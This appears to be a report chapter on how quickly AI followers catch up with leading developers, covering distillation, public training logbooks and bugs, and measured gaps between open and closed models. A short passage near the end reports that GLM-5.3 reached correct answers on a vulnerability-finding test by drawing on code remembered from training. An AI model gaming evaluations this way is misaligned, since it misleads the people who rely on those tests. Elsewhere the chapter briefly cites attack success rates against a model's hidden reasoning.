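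Followers who can't distil a training trick from another model's outputs may still get it easily in other ways. BLOOM's and GLM-130B's engineers independently found different ways to stabilise the embedding. DeepSeek published its method for balancing load across experts, and Reka's founders remembered which designs had worked at Google. A trick can therefore be very valuable to its inventor for a few months without holding rivals back for long. Several companies also matched GPT-3's scale within 20 months by training on human-written text, so distillation can't explain how they caught up.

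A short, steady lag can also hide a large difference in skill. Suppose a leader releases a better model every four months, and a follower needs four months to collect each model's answers, train on them and release the result. The follower will always be four months behind, whether its engineers could have built the model alone in six months or would have needed three years. The difference would show only if the follower lost access to the leader's models.

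Developers may be starting to cut off followers' access to the outputs they could train on. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public and says it has seen no attempts to distil them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, automated attacks on the hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The time followers take to match models they cannot query would be better evidence of their own skill.

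### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's June 2026 report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a reasoning model that the company says it trained "without distillation from third-party models", though it did distil its own models. Its engineers used no text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the web data they collected. As DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero, they began reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on examples of reasoning.

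MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Before reinforcement learning, Microsoft trained it on 33.6 trillion tokens, using about 6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.36 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as for DeepSeek-V3. In Microsoft's tests, it scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, where R1 had scored 75%, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft considers it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

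By Microsoft's figures, a company can come within about four months of a good commercial model without training on a rival's answers. Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model, so Microsoft was further behind the leaders than that. Microsoft published its report 21 months after OpenAI announced o1 and 17 months after DeepSeek described a method. These dates don't show how long the work took, but Microsoft concedes that a model acquires abilities faster through distillation.

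The report also shows what a developer has to work out for itself. Microsoft's engineers tested each proposed change on a series of increasingly large models, because improvements often shrink as models grow. In one comparison, a model with experts in every other layer needed about as much arithmetic as one with experts in every layer, but reached the same result in about three-quarters of the time. They also found that DeepSeek's method for balancing the experts was no better than an ordinary penalty, as long as the program measured the balance over the whole batch of text. This slightly supports Patel's argument, since a team that didn't know DeepSeek's method would have lost little.

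MAI-Thinking-1 is evidence that followers can catch up without distillation. It is consistent with Patel's view that data drives progress, because Microsoft had the money to license and prepare its own data. Microsoft was also not an ordinary outsider, because an agreement announced in October 2025 gives it rights to confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models. Its engineers may have had access to knowledge that OpenAI withholds from everyone else.

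## Fully documented training runs and written guides

Developers who can't collect a stronger model's answers have to train well without them. Since 2021, more and more groups have published what they know about training, including their mistakes. Stas Bekman, one of BLOOM's engineers, wrote *Machine Learning Engineering*, a free handbook with chapters on number formats, checkpoints, faulty networks and reading loss curves. In February 2024, its *Resources* page listed six public training logbooks, one from 2021, three from 2022 and two from 2023.

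Some later projects also released or reused public training text and code, so an outsider with enough chips could repeat much of the work. The table covers four of these projects, with compute estimated using the usual rule of thumb.

| | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | SmolLM3 | AuroraGPT-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Stanford | Hugging Face | Argonne National Laboratory |
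| Parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion | 3 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens | 5.5 trillion | 6.4 trillion | 11 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| Chips | Up to 1,024 H100s | Google TPUs | 384 H100s | 3,072 Intel GPUs |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.3 × 10²² FLOP |

### How good the models are

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 core contributors and compares Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning version, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, whose training data is private. Olmo was trained on about a sixth as much text. It scored higher on the 2025 AIME (78.1% against 70.9%) but lower on graduate-level science (57.5% against 67.3%). Ai2 had some help from existing models, since Olmo's post-training data included AI-generated examples of long reasoning.

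Marin 32B had a much smaller team. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one researcher kept the training going through the summer of 2025 while mostly working on other things. Marin reports an average of 65.2% on 19 tests, level with Google's Gemma 3 27B (65.1%) and behind Qwen 2.5 32B (68.1%), with a large deficit in mathematics. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that SmolLM3 beat Meta and Alibaba models of the same size and was competitive with some models with 4 billion parameters. All these comparisons come from the developers or their partners. Argonne's engineers compared AuroraGPT only with their other models and with random guessing.

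Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the recipe. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. By the rule of thumb, the chips therefore did useful work at about 30% of their maximum speed, compared with 19% for OPT-175B on a similar number of chips. In March, Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a new design that matched Olmo 3's MMLU score after 49% fewer tokens (Ai2, 2026).

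### Bugs behind a normal loss curve

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a book-length guide built around SmolLM3. The team had already trained several models, and they tested their design and data thoroughly before the main run. Trials and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as much as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook.

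Training still slowed down sharply within hours of the launch. The shared storage system was too full to keep all 24 terabytes of text ready, so the engineers copied the text to every machine. The slowdowns continued, even when they tested a single machine, which ruled out broken hardware. They traced the problem to the program that supplies the text, which built an index that grew with the number of training steps. The index had stayed small in their short trials. (The playbook prints the settings for the short and long test runs under each other's labels, so readers need to be careful here too.)

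The engineers switched to a program they had used for an earlier model, and the loss became noisy because one long, bad file could now fill a whole batch. They recognised the pattern from a shuffling bug they had seen a few years earlier, and reshuffled the text.

The most expensive bug did not show up in the loss. After about a trillion tokens, or two days of training, the engineers compared SmolLM3 with saved checkpoints of its predecessor, SmolLM2. The new model had nearly twice as many parameters but scored lower at the same point in training. The engineers had tested almost every difference between the two models except the code that splits each layer between chips, which SmolLM2 had not needed. So they trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version was worse.

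Each chip fills its part of a layer with random starting numbers, but both chips in a pair were using the same random seed, so they drew the same numbers. Within a day of noticing the gap, the engineers found the fix, which was to add the chip's position to the seed. They restarted the run because continuing would have used almost twice SmolLM2's training compute to produce a model about as good.

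Meta had lost trials to a bug in the same kind of code four years earlier, but nobody suspected the code because the results of Hugging Face's small trials with the split had looked sensible. A team training its first model would have had no earlier model like SmolLM2 to compare with. It could instead compare with another group's checkpoints. The playbook recommends asking other groups for theirs, and Ai2 now publishes its own.

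Argonne's engineers had a more severe problem of this kind. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose loss looked reasonable but which still scored no better than chance on an easy science test after more than 17,000 training steps. The program was storing the parameters themselves in bfloat16. The parameters in the normalisation layers start at exactly 1, and the next number bfloat16 can represent is about 1.0078. A typical update was 0.000016, so the program rounded the result back to 1 every time.

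The program probably rounded away many corrections to the other parameters too, which would help to explain why the model learned so little. Foreman and colleagues say these parameters trained normally because they were much smaller, typically about 0.02, but bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, a gap still several times larger than the correction. The engineers now store the parameters in 32 bits and use bfloat16 only for the main calculations. After this change, a 20-billion-parameter version went from 27% to 44% on the science test within 800 training steps.

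BLOOM's engineers had guarded against similar rounding errors in 2022 by computing sums in 32-bit precision. Argonne had moved to new training software, where one setting brought the problem back.

### Marin's loss spikes

Marin's team trained its larger model with the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model, which had trained without serious trouble. The larger model's loss spiked often but recovered quickly. According to Marin's working log, the team felt reassured because the model was far ahead of its smaller ones for the same compute. The log was public, so people wrote in, some to say the run was doomed and others to say the spikes were acceptable.

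The team first lowered the limit on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2. It then limited the size of the updates to the model's weights, and later skipped unusually large updates at the suggestion of Luca Soldaini, an Olmo researcher. At best, these measures made the spikes less severe. By step 80,000, about 40% of the way through the final model's training, the spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimiser's record of past gradients helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimiser soon failed too.

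The team fixed the loss spikes by adding QK-Norm, the extra normalisation step in the attention calculation, to the existing model and continuing training from step 80,000. The loss jumped once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps), and did not spike again.

Researchers at Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes. Marin's team knew this but decided not to use it, partly because its smaller model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. Meta also seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. The team now blames its "hubris", though the evidence at the time was mixed. The remedy was already written down, but deciding whether this model needed it took judgement, and the team decided wrongly.

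Marin also inherited a mistake from a data collection published by Ai2. Near the end of training, it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. It scored much better with a slightly different question format, which made the team suspicious. The mathematics data taken from Ai2's collection contained the test questions in that other format, and training on them had made the model worse at handling the usual one. The team had removed the file from its instructions, but an old copy remained on the cluster.

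### Old and new failures

| Failure | 2021–2022 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers too large for FP16 | OPT-175B, BLOOM's trial model, GLM-130B | Largely gone, since most teams use bfloat16 |
| Loss spikes | The same three models | Marin 32B, but not its next two large models |
| Bug in the code that splits layers | OPT-175B | SmolLM3 |
| Text in the wrong order | GLM-130B | SmolLM3, Marin 32B |
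| Broken machines | Many restarts by hand | Mostly automatic restarts |
| Experts that fall out of use | These models had no experts | Arcee's Trinity Large |

A good default setting prevents a failure for every team that keeps it. Bugs are harder to get rid of because teams keep changing their software. SmolLM3's slow index came with a new data program, and Argonne's rounding problem came with a new training library. A rare bug appeared in Marin's latest model only after the team moved from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

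Hardware still fails, but recovering from failures takes less manual work. Foreman and colleagues cite Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours. That is between three and four failures a week for every 1,000 chips, compared with about 12 for OPT-175B. Although each chip caused far fewer interruptions, the run as a whole stopped more than four times as often. Software handled 99% of the recoveries. Restarting every time by hand, as Meta's engineers often did in 2021, would have made a run of this size close to unmanageable.

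Automatic recovery needs its own know-how. Argonne's program restarts any job that produces no output for a set time, because a stuck job can still pass the usual checks. In May 2026, one training job stopped producing output at step 37. Half an hour later the program stopped the job, replaced a machine more or less at random because no error message identified the faulty one, and restarted training successfully.

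Mixture-of-experts models have a different problem, which is keeping work balanced among their experts. The start-up Arcee trained Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 33 days. In early runs, some of its 256 experts stopped receiving any tokens and the model stopped improving, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Arcee blamed a balancing method that made the same fixed correction whether an expert was slightly or hugely overloaded, so the experts' workloads kept swinging. DeepSeek had published a method with the same kind of fixed correction and used it successfully for V3. Arcee made the correction proportional to the imbalance and smoothed it over time, and the final run had no loss spikes. But because time was short, Arcee introduced five other stabilising changes at once, so nobody knows how much the new method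 contributed.

### Marin's uneventful run

Marin joined the non-profit Open Athena in 2025 and grew from one full-time employee to ten. In August 2026 it began training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife paid for the chips. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the run behaved "almost boringly well" in its first weeks. The system recovered from hardware failures by itself, so the team did not set up an alarm for the engineer on call. Hall says the aim was to turn what once depended on "improvisation and heroics" into science and infrastructure.

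The run ended on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the end date given in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). It covered 18 trillion tokens and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute used for Marin 32B.

The quiet run followed an extensive search for problems. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) says his biggest worry was problems the team did not know about. In the month before the launch, he used the new chips as much as possible and looked through many graphs without a particular question in mind. One bug made a measurement collapse about once in 10,000 steps, and in only about one run in ten. One design looked fine until he raised the embedding's learning rate by 20%, when the largest gradient spikes went from about six times the usual size to about 60 times. Dial describes this habit clearly enough for others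 to copy, but they would still need to be able to recognise an odd graph.

The project also publishes its small decisions. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists each experiment with its log and a short conclusion. The entry on z-loss, a small penalty that stops the model's scores for the next token from growing without limit, reads: "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." Dial later found that without the penalty, the loss blew up when he trained a model on far more text than usual. The team had adopted the penalty before it knew how much it mattered, so the entry would not have warned a reader against dropping it.

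### Whether a beginner could follow the guides

The people who produced these records already knew a lot. Hugging Face's team had worked on BLOOM and several later models. Marin credits Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, among others, for advice on the spikes, and thanks many more people who helped privately. Nobody has run a controlled test comparing novices who have the guides with novices who don't.

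*From Base to Reasoning Model*, the company Pluralis' account of its own work, is the nearest thing to a test. It reports that one researcher, following a recipe based mainly on SmolLM3's, reproduced the main stages of post-training on a single machine within weeks. This suggests that the written recipe saves a great deal of time, but it provides little evidence about beginners or about pretraining on hundreds of chips, where many of the failures above occurred.

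Hugging Face's playbook suggests that a guide can't replace practice. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and tells new teams to build a model every two or three months. It also estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough chips. These claims are compatible if guides reduce the number of people a project needs more than they reduce the practice each person needs. Argonne now teaches the subject in a session of about an hour and a half, and Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, devotes an hour of it to keeping a run going.

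Post-training is less well documented than pretraining. Marin's Snowball, a mixture of experts with 67 billion parameters, had no loss spikes in pretraining. The team then made more than 100 post-trained versions, 14 of which went into the released model. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that free software for reinforcement learning is immature and that good public data is scarce. It estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Some of that gap must come from money and data, since Marin chose not to buy private datasets as other new laboratories have.

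The fully documented runs are also small by the standards of the leading companies. Marin's largest used 768 GB200 chips and about three-quarters as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost two years earlier. Problems that appear only on tens of thousands of chips may still be known only inside a few companies. The public recipes could also be far from the best. The start-up Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched one of DeepSeek's latest pretrained models with about a fiftieth of the compute. If outsiders confirm this, the guides lack something worth far more than any of the fixes described here, but so far only Magic has reported the result.

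AI coding agents might make up for a beginner's lack of experience. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, says its model Inkling can write scripts to fine-tune itself and evaluate the result, according to a Register article reposted on SoylentNews (2026). Writing such scripts is the part of the job the guides already explain best. A harder test would be to give an agent SmolLM3's smooth loss curve at a trillion tokens, with the seed bug still in the code, and see whether it compares the model's scores with SmolLM2's.

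## How far open models trailed closed ones in 2025 and 2026

Marin and Ai2 publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Many other developers publish only the finished parameters, and the best of these open-weight models are much closer to the leading models than Marin's and Ai2's are. Researchers can track the replication lag from month to month by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Most estimates for 2025 and 2026 fall between two and ten months, far less than open models took to match GPT-3. Most of the leading open developers are experienced Chinese companies, so these figures don't show how fast a beginner could catch up.

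### How to measure a gap in months

To measure the lag, researchers score many models on a common scale and find how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open model has today. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The top ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so an open model 5 points behind the leader is about 5 ÷ 15 × 12 = 4 months behind.

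For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored slightly less in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November, so the best closed models had been above Kimi's level for at least five months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7. Its lead of about 6 points also equals about five months of progress at 15 points a year.

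These scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, a stronger model that OpenAI released three days later. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the test results many times and recalculating the index each time. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. They repeated the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May and found an average gap of four months.

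That rule counts uncertain cases in open models' favor. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months. They also found an average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which at 15 points a year is just over six months.

Epoch had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The gap may have widened slightly since then, but the one-month change is smaller than the difference between the two rules' results.

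### The leading models in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days between the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the public release of the open model's parameters.

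| Open model | Developer | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

An open model's lag is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. An average over every day, like Epoch's, will therefore be longer than the lags measured at release.

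On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368 points. The top open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, and the top American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323.

Artificial Analysis also has an Intelligence Index, whose tests it changes more often. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53 on version 4.3. By late November, Artificial Analysis had changed its method again, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best closed model's lead seems to have doubled from 9 points to 18 in five months, but some of the increase comes from the new tests, on which Chinese models did worse.

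The gap in points and the gap in months can also change by different amounts when the tests stay the same. If a closed developer releases a much better model, the gap in points grows immediately, but the gap in months hardly changes because it is counted from the date when closed models first reached the open model's level.

### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one of two government bodies that run their own evaluations, tested two open models on cyberattack skills in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

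The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was a set of simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models for cyberattacks even when it came out. DeepSeek's gap on the longest tasks was therefore more than seven months, which the headline range does not show.

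UK AISI warns against generalizing from these results to other skills. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also says the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers more subjects. In May it put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly GPT-5's level. CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the results, using this formula:

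chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). On a task that V4-Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

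CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. UK AISI and CAISI tested its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks built on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

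### Six lags for one model

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups looked for the closed model it most resembled. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (Yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) gives separate results for all subjects and for cyberattacks, and quotes Z.ai's claim about programming.

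| Tester | Skills tested | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Programming | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

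Open models look closer to closed ones on public tests partly because developers can prepare for those tests. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although Z.ai's claim would put GLM-5.2 well ahead. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro looked about two months behind closed models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not pick ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

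*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would be about enough to explain the difference between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight, although the two also use different rules. The analysis also suggests that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often rent open models from outside companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies may run the models badly. That can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the open models on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce the developers' scores on a public test.

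Whether a test is secret only partly explains how large a gap it shows. On CAISI's public collection of hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On three public mathematics exams, both models scored between 96% and 100%. When every good model scores near 100% on a test, the scores can't show how far apart the models are, so an index that contains many easy tests will make the gap look small. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that researchers should not judge models from different years by a single set of tests.

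Llama 3.1 405B is an extreme example of how a model can catch up on common tasks long before it does on unfamiliar ones. It was 71 days behind in Raschka's table, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, it had only just reached the level of GPT-4, which was more than a year old.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware. It based the estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete, which it found doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but small errors in either rate would greatly change that date. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described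 its report as partly advocacy.

### Models that companies hold back

All these estimates start from the date when a closed model became available or a developer announced it. As with DeepMind's Gopher, the developer had a working model before then. The gap between what two laboratories can do at a given moment is:

gap inside the laboratories = measured gap + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

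OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and began selling access to it in April 2025, 117 days later. Open developers usually wait less. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to release the parameters by 27 July. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks for safety tests. If a closed developer waited four months and an open one two weeks, a measured gap of four months between their releases would mean a real gap of seven and a half months.

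Restricted releases cause a similar problem for Raschka's method, which counts only models the public can use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. If an open model matched it before any company sold an equally good model to the public, the method would show no lag.

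Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. In their test on Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Z.ai reached this level less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

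Other estimates put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber skills. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of its 13 simulated attacks, the best result it had seen from an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3.

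Irregular also planted flaws in public software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code remembered from training helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the finding makes such tests less reliable in general but does not show that they overstate GLM-5.3's ability relative to closed models.

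### What a gap of a few months can mean

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December 2026) puts Chinese developers about six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. We would expect a much longer lag if computing power were all that mattered. The same source adds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

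Epoch's estimates of training compute show the puzzle for a single pair of models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, 173 days after GPT-5, and scored less than two points below it:

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 150.0 | 148.2 |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Moonshot seems to have used about an eleventh of OpenAI's compute. Dario Amodei estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, which would explain a factor of about two over 173 days and leave a factor of about six. Some of that may be error, since Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and some may come from preparing for public tests. The rest could come from published methods, training on other models' outputs, experienced staff or Moonshot's own engineering skill. The two scores would be the same whichever of these explanations is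 right.

Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses and is not subject to American export controls. Yet its open model, Ergo, was about six months behind the closed leaders on Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so chips alone can't explain who is ahead among open developers. Moonshot may be more skilled at training language models, or it may have gained more from other companies' outputs. Amazon may also have put less effort into an open model than Moonshot, whose business depends on its models.

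GLM-5.3 shows how quickly an experienced follower can improve a model without repeating pretraining. Z.ai announced it two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same pretrained model. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and new artificial environments for the model to practise in. If post-training takes as much tacit knowledge as John Schulman said, Z.ai had acquired a good deal of it by 2026.

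GLM-5.3 is also a partial test of how much followers depend on copying. Z.ai could not openly buy access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models. Z.ai's near match on the Chrome flaws suggests that a follower can develop at least one advanced skill without training on Mythos Preview's answers. But Z.ai could have learned from weaker closed models that were on sale, and the American government accuses it of doing so on a large scale.

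Chinese developers' reported problems in late 2026 concern chips and access to other models. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. It also cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek faced stronger defences against distillation. DeepSeek is also moving to Huawei's chips and must adapt its software libraries to them. Neither report mentions a lack of skill, but companies have little reason to disclose one.

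Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. If Chinese developers lost access only to chips, or only to other models' outputs, the effect on the gap could show how much they had relied on that resource. But they are now losing some access to both at the same time, so if the gap widens in 2027, its size alone won't show which loss caused it.
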